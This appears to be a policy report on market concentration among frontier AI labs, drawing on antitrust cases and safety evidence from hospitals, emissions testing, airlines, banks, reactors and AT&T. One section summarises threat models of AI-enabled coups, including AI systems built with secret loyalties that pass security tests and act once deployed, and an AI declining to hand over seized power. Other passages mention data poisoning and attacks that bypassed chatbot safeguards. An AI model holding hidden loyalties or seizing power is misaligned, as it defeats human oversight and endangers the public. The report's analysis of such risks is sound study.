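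Several labs still compete at the frontier of AI. OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023, but in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs". Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that he saw no concentration problem at the time because the labs kept overtaking one another on benchmarks.

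That is good evidence of rivalry, but weaker evidence of low concentration. Five labs with equal shares would score 2,000 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, above the 1,800 threshold US agencies use for a highly concentrated market, and unequal shares would score higher. The count also leaves out chips and cloud computing, which have fewer suppliers.

If costs push the market towards a few firms, supporters of a horizontal break-up face a problem, because the same costs will push the newly separated firms to consolidate again. A court that split a lab in two might later see one half fail or sell itself to a competitor.

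### Power that nobody can check

Companies with market power can already do a good deal of harm to their customers. Vipra and Korinek note that a model provider can withdraw access from any business that depends on it, and has a motive to do so once it sells competing products. The more serious worry concerns the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a person who seized a country in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. They describe three routes:

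- A head of state or general replaces people with AI systems that obey only them.
- The leaders of an AI project build in a secret loyalty to themselves. The systems pass their security tests, and act on the loyalty after the armed forces have adopted them.
- A few insiders keep the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

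Forethought's note explains why concentration would make this easier. A company with no rivals has less reason to sell its best system, so its leaders can more easily keep it for themselves. Fewer independent experts would be able to find a hidden loyalty. A government can also work more closely with one project than with five, which removes some of the separation between political and technical power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI improved itself quickly enough.

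One objection to the warning that a company's leaders could use AI to stage a coup is that they face courts, elections and an army they don't command. This is true now, but Davidson and colleagues are concerned with a time when AI does much of the work of those institutions. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about future systems.

A better objection is that more labs means more people who could try to seize power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone at a lone lab would do so. Five labs with independent risks would be safer in total only if the chance at each was below about 2.1%. Rivals that watch and expose each other might lower it that far, but nobody knows. The same arithmetic applies to labs losing control of their AI by accident, though rivals may help less there, since they would have to notice the problem and be able to stop it. The two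 dangers are also connected, because a plotter who relied on AI would have to give it the means to take power, and it might not hand that power over.

A single project could have strict rules about who may use its AI and for what. Forethought doubts that these would last, because a project with no competitors could drop them and still survive. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which is possible only if several exist. This is a much stronger reason to prevent a monopoly than to turn five labs into six.

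### Single points of failure

Von Thun warned in 2023 that hospitals, banks and government services would come to depend on a few AI and cloud companies, and that a fault at one company could disrupt all these services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of AI risks, similarly says that a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. Vipra and Korinek point out that someone could plant such a flaw by tampering with the training data.

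Outages are the most easily observed risk of relying on a few AI companies. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning, which Walker (2026) described as unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that lasted until 16:16 UTC, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had a failure at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Bell's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

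That apology suggests a shared dependency, but nobody has shown that the three failures had a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and the network company Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time, and that the overlap may have been a coincidence. Whatever the cause, a business that kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude could rely on neither for about half an hour.

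Other outages of 2026 had clearer causes and varied in how far they spread:

- In October, a cable fault and a badly configured backup system cut power to one of Google's data centres in London. Services were down for about six hours, and customers such as HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail felt the effects, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*.
- On 12 November, two software bugs took Microsoft's email service offline for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes, as Deutscher reported in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026). The fault also reached OpenAI and Anthropic, though the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, in *微软突发，大面积宕机* (2026), mentions only the connectors that link their assistants to Microsoft's office software.
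- On 23 November, all the main Claude models returned errors for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Customers who had spread their work over several of Anthropic's models gained nothing from it.

These cases support the premise, but dominant companies are not the only cause of such failures. In the same week as Microsoft's failure, a router problem at a single Federal Aviation Administration site led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. US officials thought the recent outages happened because companies were repairing software much faster than before, after AI had found thousands of security flaws. A smaller cloud company would have to make as many repairs with fewer engineers.

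A hidden flaw in a popular model could do more damage than an outage, which is obvious and which engineers usually end within a day. Adding developers may not help much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models from different companies seem to process information in similar ways and may therefore share weaknesses. After a horizontal break-up, both halves of the company would have copies of the same model, so they would share all its flaws at first. It is uncertain how much a variety of models protects against such failures, and the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found little research on how to predict or prevent them.

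Regulators can also address dependence on a few suppliers directly. Britain has a regime for "critical third parties", the outside suppliers on which many financial firms rely. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) predicts that the regime will cover major AI and cloud providers. Suppliers under such a regime must show that they can withstand and recover from failures, whatever their market share.

### What monopoly profits pay for

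Vipra and Korinek's last argument against concentration is that it could make AI more dangerous sooner. A few dominant firms earn higher profits than many competing ones would, and they can use their size to get better terms from chip makers and engineers. They can therefore afford larger and more capable models, which can do more harm.

In the race models, the opposite holds, because a firm with fewer rivals has less reason to hurry. Both effects can be real. Competition affects how fast a company tries to go, within the limits set by its money, so a rich company with one close rival may be the worst combination.

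The premise doesn't fit the frontier labs very well, because much of their money comes from investors rather than from monopoly profits on AI. But some of those investors, such as Amazon and Nvidia, earn their profits in other concentrated markets. The premise therefore applies best to the money that older businesses put into AI, which vertical separation would reduce. That might slow the growth of capabilities, which many AI safety researchers would welcome, though most supporters of vertical separation want it for other reasons.

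Vipra and Korinek want antitrust agencies to keep the market open to newcomers, and regulators to treat the leading developers like public utilities, with standards for safety, reliability and fair access. They would break companies up only as a last resort, dividing them by function, as the US government did with the telephone company AT&T. They suggest, for example, that investors in frontier labs could be kept out of computing power and search, but none of their examples would create another frontier lab.

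### Inspection, security and safety research

The first argument for leaving AI in few hands is that three labs are easier to supervise than thirty, because inspectors need skilled staff, access to unreleased models and secure places to work at each one. But a break-up would be more likely to turn three labs into four, which a government should be able to supervise. Ease of oversight is therefore a good argument against having dozens of frontier labs, but only a weak one against dividing a single company.

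Regulators can also inspect a few firms more easily than they can make them follow rules. Vipra and Korinek expect regulatory capture to get worse as the market becomes more concentrated, because the companies have more to gain from it. Von Thun adds that officials may defer to the companies' expertise. When there are several labs, a regulator can check one lab's claims against the others' practices, and Forethought expects competitors to examine each other's systems. A regulator supervising a single lab would lose both sources of information.

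The leading labs also don't control all the dangerous technology. In 2023 programmers used the published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Meta's Llama to design attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. A government that closely supervised OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have had to address the risks from Llama.

Security is a stronger argument for leaving AI to a few large firms. Every developer has to protect its model weights from theft, so fewer developers would mean fewer sets of defences. A merged project would have more to spend on security and would probably get more help from the state. But Forethought points out that it would be a more tempting target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate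 projects would have had. A government could instead provide or require strong security at several labs, and Forethought thinks the US would be willing to because it doesn't want China to steal the weights.

Safety research is also expensive, but that only means a lab has to reach a certain size to do it. Half of OpenAI in late 2026 would still be worth far more than the whole company was when Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023, and nobody has shown that it would have too little money to do good safety work. A more convincing argument against a break-up is that it would separate researchers who work well together.

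A company that can afford safety research may also choose not to fund it. Vipra and Korinek suggest requiring frontier developers to spend on safety research in proportion to their risks. The rule is modelled on banking, where large banks must hold capital in proportion to the risks they take. The public could then benefit from the companies' wealth without having to trust their intentions.

### Less careful rivals and China

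If a break-up weakens the most careful company, a less careful one may take the lead. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had said they put safety first, while Meta's chief AI scientist seemed to regard most safety concerns as overblown. Vipra and Korinek thought it would be prudent to let the current leaders stay ahead if one believed their statements, but warned that the pursuit of profit could override these commitments. The argument therefore holds only for a company whose care outsiders can verify. It is also much weaker against a rule that applies to all companies than against breaking up just one.

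One argument for leaving AI in few hands is that competing with China requires national champions, companies that a government protects because it wants them to win abroad. Forethought sets out the safety case for a large American lead, which is that only a country far ahead can pause at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen that lead, while breaking up the big companies would divide their computing power among more firms.

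Each step of this argument is open to question. A merged American project might become slow and bureaucratic, and it might lead China to merge its own projects or try harder to steal the results. Forethought finds the net effect on the race with China unclear. If merging could provoke China, a break-up might have the opposite effect, though nobody seems to have studied this. Vipra and Korinek note that technology companies can use the race as a convenient argument when they lobby the government.

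The US has a clear but limited lead over China in AI, according to the available figures. US developers produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated that the US had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China 15%. China's best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were still some months behind the leading American models in late 2026.

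A break-up that disrupted a leading lab for a year could erase a lead of a few months over China, but only if the lead depended on that lab. Baasch describes five labs that keep overtaking each other, which suggests that it doesn't. If one were disrupted, four others would still be competing. This rivalry is the White House's reason for leaving the AI market alone, but it is also a reason to doubt that any one company is indispensable.

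The champions' defenders have a better argument based on computing power. If five labs had equally shared the 75% of computing power that the US held in the dataset, each would have had 15%, as much as all of China. Splitting one of those labs in two would have left each half with 7.5%. A Chinese project that pooled the country's resources could then have trained a larger model than either half, even though the US total would not have changed.

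Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it is very unsure of this. It puts the chance of a disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and says that a much higher risk could change its answer. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. Forethought was asking whether to merge several projects into one, so its conclusion is a reason to block a merger into a monopoly but has little bearing on a split that would add one lab.

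### Three imagined markets

The two arguments give different advice in different markets, and three simple ones show where.

Suppose that a single company builds all advanced AI, spends heavily on safety and welcomes inspectors. It has no domestic rivals to race, and there is only one set of weights to guard. Every argument for leaving AI in few hands applies to this case, but they all depend on the company staying careful. Its leaders could change their minds or lose their jobs, and by then the high cost of entry would have kept out anyone able to replace the company. Customers would also have no alternative during an outage.

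A horizontal break-up would give up the main benefit of leaving AI in few hands, which is the absence of a race. Forethought has a design that would keep more of that benefit. The central project would only train and test the basic model, and several private companies would adapt it and sell it to the public. This would reduce the monopolist's hold over customers, but it would do less about secret loyalties, because every company would be building on the same model.

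Suppose that five equal labs all neglect safety. Power is less concentrated, and customers can switch when one service fails. But any of the five could cause a disaster, and each has a reason to hurry. Splitting them would add more careless labs, while merging them would slow the race but leave one careless company in control.

Neither argument helps much here, because the number of firms isn't the main problem. Five firms are few enough for a regulator to inspect them all. Vipra and Korinek propose licences that a developer could lose by causing harm, which would address the carelessness directly. Forethought suggests that developers should need a central body's approval to train any much more capable model, which would also slow the race.

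Suppose two labs compete for every customer but run on the same cloud. The cloud is down 0.5% of the time, and each lab has separate faults that take it down for another 0.5%. A customer of one lab loses about 87 hours of service a year. A customer who can switch between the labs still loses about 44, nearly all because of the cloud. If each lab had its own equally reliable cloud, and the faults were independent, both labs would be down together for less than an hour a year.

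If two AI labs run on the same company's cloud, forcing that company to sell any stake in one of them would remove a motive for favouring that lab, but both labs would still depend on the same machines. A shared cloud would help a regulator, because inspectors could measure both labs' computing power and enforce a limit in one place. A second cloud would make that slightly harder but would make the service far more reliable, and it would benefit customers much more than a third lab on the first cloud.

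## Competition, safety and break-ups in other industries

Nobody can yet measure how the number of AI labs affects the number of disasters. Economists have studied similar questions in older industries by comparing deaths, accidents or illegal test results between markets with many competitors and markets with few. The results are mixed. More competition was associated with worse care in English hospitals in the 1990s, but with better care or no change after 2006. It led garages in New York to give illegal test results, while American nuclear reactors became safer after their new owners began selling power at market prices. The effect of competition seems to depend on what buyers can see, who suffers when something goes wrong, and whether a regulator enforces a minimum standard.

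### One health service, two results

The National Health Service (NHS), which provides free care in England, has twice made its hospitals compete. In the 1990s, hospitals bargained over prices with the local bodies that paid for treatment. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, counted how many other hospitals lay within 30 minutes' drive of each hospital, and used deaths after heart attacks as a measure of quality. Hospitals with more competitors had higher death rates. The gap was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology.

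Waiting times got shorter, however. In the journal version of the study, Propper and colleagues point out that hospitals competed mainly on price and that buyers had little information about quality. Hospitals therefore improved what buyers could observe and economised on the rest. One weakness of the study is that it looks at heart attacks, which are emergencies, so patients don't choose between hospitals. Hospitals may have moved money from emergency care to planned operations, so overall quality could have risen.

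In 2006 the government tried again under different rules. Patients who needed planned treatment could choose from at least four hospitals and had more public information to guide them. Hospitals increasingly received a fixed payment for each patient, so they could not compete on price. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, who had also worked on the 1990s study, compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to those with few. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher where competition was strongest than where it was weakest, with no measurable increase in spending.

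That is a large effect, and a later study found less. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) used the records of almost 600,000 emergency patients, whereas Gaynor's team used hospital averages from two years. It also adjusted for the type of heart attack or stroke, and for changes over time in how age and other illnesses affect survival. It estimates that the reform lowered the death rate after hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, against an average of 3.5%, but the margin of error runs from 0.01 to 1.22 points. It found no clear effect for heart attacks and strokes.

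The second reform did not repeat the harm of the first, but medicine and much else changed between them, so the contrast doesn't prove that fixed prices and better information made the difference. The comparison is still unusually informative because the health service and the measure of quality were the same.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, at a price set by the state. Car owners want to pass, and a garage that fails them may lose their repair business, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

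*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages and other testing sites from 2007 to 2010. Each additional site within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, one more competitor led to a pass for about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Each new competitor had a smaller effect than the last, but the pass rate kept rising up to the sixth.

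The effect of competition became slightly larger when Bennett and colleagues controlled for neighbourhood, model, age and mileage, so cleaner cars in cities probably don't explain it. Having other sites nearby did not increase leniency at 442 sites that test only their own fleets, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. The effect was also stronger for cars whose onboard computers were easier to reset before a test. These checks make a good case that competition caused the cheating. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones.

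New York's rules were formally strict. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but garages still found it worthwhile to cheat.

These garages are inspectors, so the closest parallel in AI is the outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord. An auditor who depends on a lab for repeat business has the same reasons to be lenient as a garage, and more competition among auditors could make them more lenient even if competition among labs did no harm. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar case in finance, where credit ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. A government could avoid the problem by assigning auditors to labs or paying the auditors itself.

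Manufacturers cheat under competition too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found more cheating on emissions where competition was fiercer. The study measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran.

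### Profits and precautions

Competition can also affect safety by lowering profits. Evidence from airlines gives some support to the argument that only rich companies can afford to be careful. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rate of each of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with its operating profit margin in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

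Profit and safety may be linked because good managers are better at both. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with its own long-run average, and the link became stronger. It was strongest among the smaller airlines, with no clear effect for the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may supervise them more tightly. The AI companies in question are among the most valuable in the world, so if they resemble any of these airlines, they most resemble the largest ones.

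Later research suggests that the link between profit and safety is not simple. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% that an airline's profit was above or below its goal, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. Madsen suggests that managers who are close to a target may cut safety spending to reach it, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms.

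Both studies measure profit, which depends on more than competition. In 1978, the US increased competition among airlines directly by ending most government control of fares and routes. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. The FAA's safety rules had stayed in place.

Banking provides the best argument that competition itself makes firms reckless. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is valuable if the bank can expect good profits for years to come, but the bank loses the charter if it fails. Suppose a bank's owners can make a bet that is equally likely to earn them $50 million or ruin the bank. Deposit insurance repays the customers, so the owners lose only the charter if the bet fails. If the charter is worth $100 million, the owners' average loss of $50 million exceeds their average gain of $25 million, so they refuse the bet. If competition has reduced the charter's value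 to $20 million, the average loss is only $10 million, so they accept.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed this explanation for why US banks ran into serious trouble in the 1980s, decades after deposit insurance was introduced. Keeley studied 85 large banks from 1970 to 1986 and found that those with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on uninsured borrowing. The weakness is that Keeley inferred market power from each bank's stock market valuation, which also reflects good management. Later studies of charter values and risk have had mixed results.

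A frontier lab's shareholders also cannot lose more than the company is worth, however much damage it does to others. But Keeley's argument is about profits a bank will keep if it does nothing rash. Much of a lab's value comes from profits it still has to win from its competitors, and in Gan's model of the race, a larger such prize makes labs hurry. A trillion-dollar valuation is therefore a weaker reason for caution than a bank charter of the same value.

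Nuclear power is evidence against the idea that market pressure makes dangerous industries careless. For decades, regulated utilities owned all US reactors and earned a return that depended little on how well they ran them. After states opened their electricity markets, the utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at the rest, and found that safety improved after the sales while the reactors generated more power. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman writes slightly more cautiously that safety did not worsen and may have improved. The explanation is that plant managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding incidents, because a reactor that has to shut down has no power to sell.

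Such a comparison would mislead if the buyers had picked reactors that were about to improve anyway. The sales also brought together reactors that many utilities had owned singly or in pairs, so the new owners were larger and more specialised as well as more exposed to the market. Supporters of large firms could therefore cite the result as easily as supporters of competition. The result also may not hold in other countries. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) studied the reliability, rather than the safety, of reactors around the world and found that the effect of opening electricity markets varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the US and Canada.

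### What decides the direction

| Setting | Can buyers judge safety? | Who bears most of the harm? | What limits corner-cutting? | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 1990s | Barely | Patients | Little, with prices open to bargaining | More heart-attack deaths |
| Hospitals after 2006 | In part | Patients | Fixed prices | Fewer deaths or no clear change |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but they want leniency | The public | Rules that garages can evade | More illegal passes |
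| Banks | Insured depositors have no reason to try | The deposit insurer | Bank supervision | More risk, on disputed evidence |
| Airlines after 1978 | Barely | Passengers and crew | FAA rules | No rise in accidents |
| Nuclear reactors | No | The public, and owners through lost output | Federal inspection | Safer or no worse |
| Frontier AI | Everyday faults yes, rare disasters no | Customers, but everyone in a catastrophe | Mostly voluntary commitments in the US | Unknown |

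Information improves safety only when the buyer is also the person at risk. New York drivers chose lenient garages because they knew they were lenient. Hospital patients want to survive, so better information gave hospitals a reason to improve.

Nuclear reactors show that an industry can stay safe without informed buyers. Households know nothing about the plant that makes their electricity, but an accident costs the owner a great deal and inspectors can close the plant. In emissions testing, the difference between older and newer cars suggests that the technical difficulty of cheating matters as much as the rule itself. A minimum standard has little effect if the regulator can't tell a clean car from one whose computer has been reset.

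This pattern comes from looking at the results afterwards, and with only six cases, other explanations could also fit. None of these studies varied information, harm and regulation separately.

Everyday AI products are most like hospitals after 2006, so competition should help, as it does in Tsoy's model. Protection against misuse is closer to emissions testing. Some customers find safeguards a nuisance, and most of the people a cyberattack would hurt aren't the lab's customers. A lab with strict safeguards can lose business to a laxer one, just as a strict garage does. Loss of control is most like a reactor accident, since customers can't judge the risk in either case.

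Older industries suggest that a government that wants more competition in AI should first set enforceable minimum safety standards. When US airlines gained more freedom to set fares in 1978, the FAA's safety rules were already in force. The NHS, by contrast, encouraged hospitals to compete in the 1990s before buyers could tell good care from bad. The US has no agency that can shut down a frontier AI lab as nuclear inspectors can shut down a reactor.

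### Where the comparison fails

Studies of ordinary markets such as airlines, hospitals and garages could understate the harm from adding another frontier lab. In these markets, the first firm to improve doesn't gain a permanent lead. A hospital that improves a year before its neighbour attracts some patients, but the neighbour can win them back. Frontier labs may believe that whoever is first will stay ahead, and most of the danger in the race models comes from that belief.

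Companies in these industries also know, more or less, which precautions work. An airline that wants fewer accidents can inspect its planes more often or hire more experienced pilots, so the airlines Rose studied could use higher profits to improve safety. AI researchers are still looking for reliable ways to control advanced systems, so a careful lab needs time as well as money.

In most of these industries, accidents are common enough that researchers can count them, and small enough that the industry can learn from them. Even with 726 yearly records from individual airlines, averaging 1.3 accidents each, Rose could not say firmly whether profits affected safety less at large airlines than at small ones. There may be no such record of AI catastrophes until it is too late. After a plane crash, passengers can switch to another airline, but an AI catastrophe could leave no competitors for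 customers to turn to.

The people who run AI labs, however, have a stronger personal reason for care than a garage owner who passes a dirty car on an emissions test. The garage owner hardly notices the extra pollution, while the people running the lab would be among the victims of a global catastrophe. But the race models already assume that each lab would lose everything in a catastrophe, and the labs in them still race.

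### The Bell System decrees

The studies described so far compare markets in which competition increased for various reasons. Evidence on breaking up a dominant company is much rarer, and most of it comes from the telephone monopoly AT&T, whose group of companies was known as the Bell System. In the 1970s Bell had about 85% of local and long-distance telephone service in the US and 82% of the market for telephone equipment. It also owned Bell Laboratories, which developed the transistor and the solar cell. The government brought two big antitrust cases against Bell that ended in consent decrees, which are settlements that a court enforces.

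The 1956 decree left Bell whole but made it license all its existing patents free of charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and Nagler (2017) found that later patents built on Bell's 17% more often in the first five years, mainly because of young and small companies. There was no such increase in the telephone equipment industry, where Bell could still shut competitors out. They conclude that free licences are not enough to end exclusion unless the company's structure also changes.

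A similar order to share AI technology might help companies that use it in medicine or engineering, but might do little for a rival lab that needed computing power from the same firm. The decree covered only patents that Bell already had, so a similar order would also be much weaker than the immediate publication that ends the race in Gan's model.

The second decree, which AT&T accepted in January 1982, took effect two years later. It separated the local telephone networks from the long-distance, equipment and research businesses. Competitors needed those networks to reach customers, and AT&T had refused to connect them. The networks became seven regional companies, which had to give every long-distance provider equal access and could not make equipment. The share of the local companies' equipment that came from AT&T's manufacturing business, Western Electric, fell from 92% in 1982 to 58%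 in 1986.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patents in the technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up was announced, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others (margin of error 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, or about 107 patents a year, but it produced as many top patents as before. Inventors also tried a wider range of technical approaches. Watzinger and Schnitzer applied a similar method to the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil and found a 14.9% rise in oil-related patents.

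Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because companies can file more of them without inventing more. Research spending in telecommunications also jumped, which makes it less likely that companies were only filing more. Watzinger and Schnitzer checked whether changes in patent law or regulation could explain the rise in patents and judged it unlikely. The small number of cases is a harder problem, since Bell was the only monopolist broken up under the main US monopoly law in a century. Patents also don't measure whether telephones or other products became safer.

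The result weakens the common objection that break-ups destroy great research laboratories. Bell Laboratories had won nine Nobel Prizes, and its most important work survived the separation, at least as measured by patent citations. But the decree kept most of the laboratory with AT&T. Bell is therefore a precedent for vertical separation but a poor guide to a horizontal break-up of OpenAI, which would divide the research staff on a larger scale than the decree did.

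### When faster innovation is the worry

Watzinger and Schnitzer count the extra patents as a benefit, as most economists would. But someone who fears that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone can make them safe would see the same result as an argument against a break-up.

The increase came because a monopolist has little interest in inventions that would replace its own products. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) describes how Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, which managers kept from the public because they feared people would make fewer calls. Americans got mobile phones two years after the Finns, although Bell had developed much of the technology. So a dominant company can delay a technology for decades. But Bell did this to protect its profits, so its example is poor evidence that a monopolist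 would hold back a technology that was both dangerous and profitable.

AI companies suppress less innovation than Bell did because several frontier labs compete, and if one withholds a useful product, another soon sells it. Breaking up AI companies would therefore probably speed up innovation less than breaking up Bell did.

Vertical separation may still affect the AI race more than a simple count of firms suggests. The Bell break-up added no competitor to any equipment market on the day it happened, but the number of companies making telephone equipment grew from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987, as the regional companies became free to buy from them. If a separate cloud business offered chips to every developer on equal terms, some developers who now build on other companies' models might train their own frontier models. In the theoretical models of the AI race, these new competitors would increase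 the danger, even though the law had not split any lab.

The effect on risk also depends on what the new companies invent. Better tools for monitoring models or securing data centres would reduce risk. Some evidence suggests that competition favours small innovations, which are easier to test before release, over large ones. *The Effects of Migration, Competition, and Patents on Innovation* (Fackler, 2017) found that when European firms faced more competition from Chinese imports, large innovations made up a smaller share of their work. But total innovation can grow at the same time, so the number of large innovations need not fall.

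An order like the 1956 decree mostly spreads existing technology to new industries. A government worried about the speed of AI development could limit such an order to models that have already proved safe in wide use. Opening up the chips and data centres that developers need to train new models is closer to the 1982 decree, and more likely to speed up the development of frontier models.

Schnitzer and Watzinger argue that a break-up like Bell's makes sense if the company controls something its competitors cannot do without, uses it to keep them out, and has competitors ready to enter. In AI, the closest equivalents are cloud computing and advanced chips. But Bell refused to connect its rivals at all, whereas Amazon and Google have sold Anthropic enormous amounts of computing power while building rival models. The case for a break-up in frontier AI therefore rests more on what the cloud companies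 could do to the labs later than on any exclusion like Bell's so far.

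## Antitrust cases against technology companies and their remedies

No US court has broken up a large technology company since the Bell System split in 1984. A judge ordered Microsoft to divide into two companies in June 2000, but an appeals court cancelled the order a year later. Since 2020, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have brought five major cases against the largest platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*. Judges have ruled on three of them. Google lost two and Meta won one, and neither company has had to sell anything.

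| | Google search | Google advertising technology | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sued | 20 October 2020 | 24 January 2023 | December 2020 |
| Ruling on whether the company broke the law | 5 August 2024: yes | 17 April 2025: yes | 18 November 2025: no |
| Sale the government wanted | Chrome, and possibly Android | Ad exchange and publisher software | Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Ruling on remedies | 2 September 2025: no sale | 2 September 2026: no sale | – |
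| Position in late 2026 | Both sides are appealing | The government may appeal | The FTC is appealing |

In the Google cases, the government wanted to separate Google's products, and no one proposed splitting Google Search itself into competing search engines. The Meta case came closer to a horizontal break-up, because an independent Instagram might have competed with Facebook. All three cases are a better guide to vertical separation or undoing a merger than to dividing a lab like OpenAI.

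### Google search

Google paid Apple, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default on their devices, including more than $26 billion in 2021. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), half of all US searches went through defaults that these contracts covered. Rivals therefore got too few searches to learn from and improve. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US monopoly law, by the way it kept its monopoly.

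The Justice Department and the states asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser at once, and its Android operating system if competition had not recovered after five years. They also wanted to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Their first proposal, in November 2024, would have forced Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, such as Anthropic. They dropped this demand in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of certain investments.

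Mehta's order lasts six years. Google must:

- make no exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini app
- give qualified competitors some of its search index and data about how people use it
- sell these competitors search results and search ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms
- disclose important changes to its advertising auctions

Mehta rejected both proposed sales, the ban on payments and the duty to report investments. He had three main objections to selling Chrome. First, an appeals court in the Microsoft case had required stronger proof for a break-up that the illegal conduct had clearly caused the monopoly, and Google had succeeded partly by having the best search engine. Second, the sale did not fit the offence. Google's contracts had harmed competition, but Google had built Chrome itself, and more than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United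 States. Third, Chrome depends on Google for sign-in, data storage and security, so a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

A court would probably raise the same objections to splitting a frontier lab. OpenAI and Anthropic grew mainly by building their own models, and judges are most willing to order a sale when a company gained its monopoly through acquisitions. Google did buy DeepMind in 2014, but it has since merged the lab with its other AI research team and built Gemini into its products, so selling the lab would now raise much the same problem as selling Chrome.

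### How generative AI changed the case

Mehta wrote that the emergence of generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in April 2025 did. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead.

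Mehta extended the remedy to AI so that Google could not use its power in search to dominate chatbots. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore apply for Google's data. But he also saw AI as a source of new competition, which made strong measures seem less necessary. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes him as being prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover.

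The evidence that AI would weaken Google's search monopoly was mixed. Google's AI summaries had increased its US searches by 1.5 to 2%. Microsoft had added AI to its Bing search engine but, as far as Mehta knew, had not gained any market share. Mehta based his caution on a forecast, since he accepted that AI had not yet fundamentally changed the search market.

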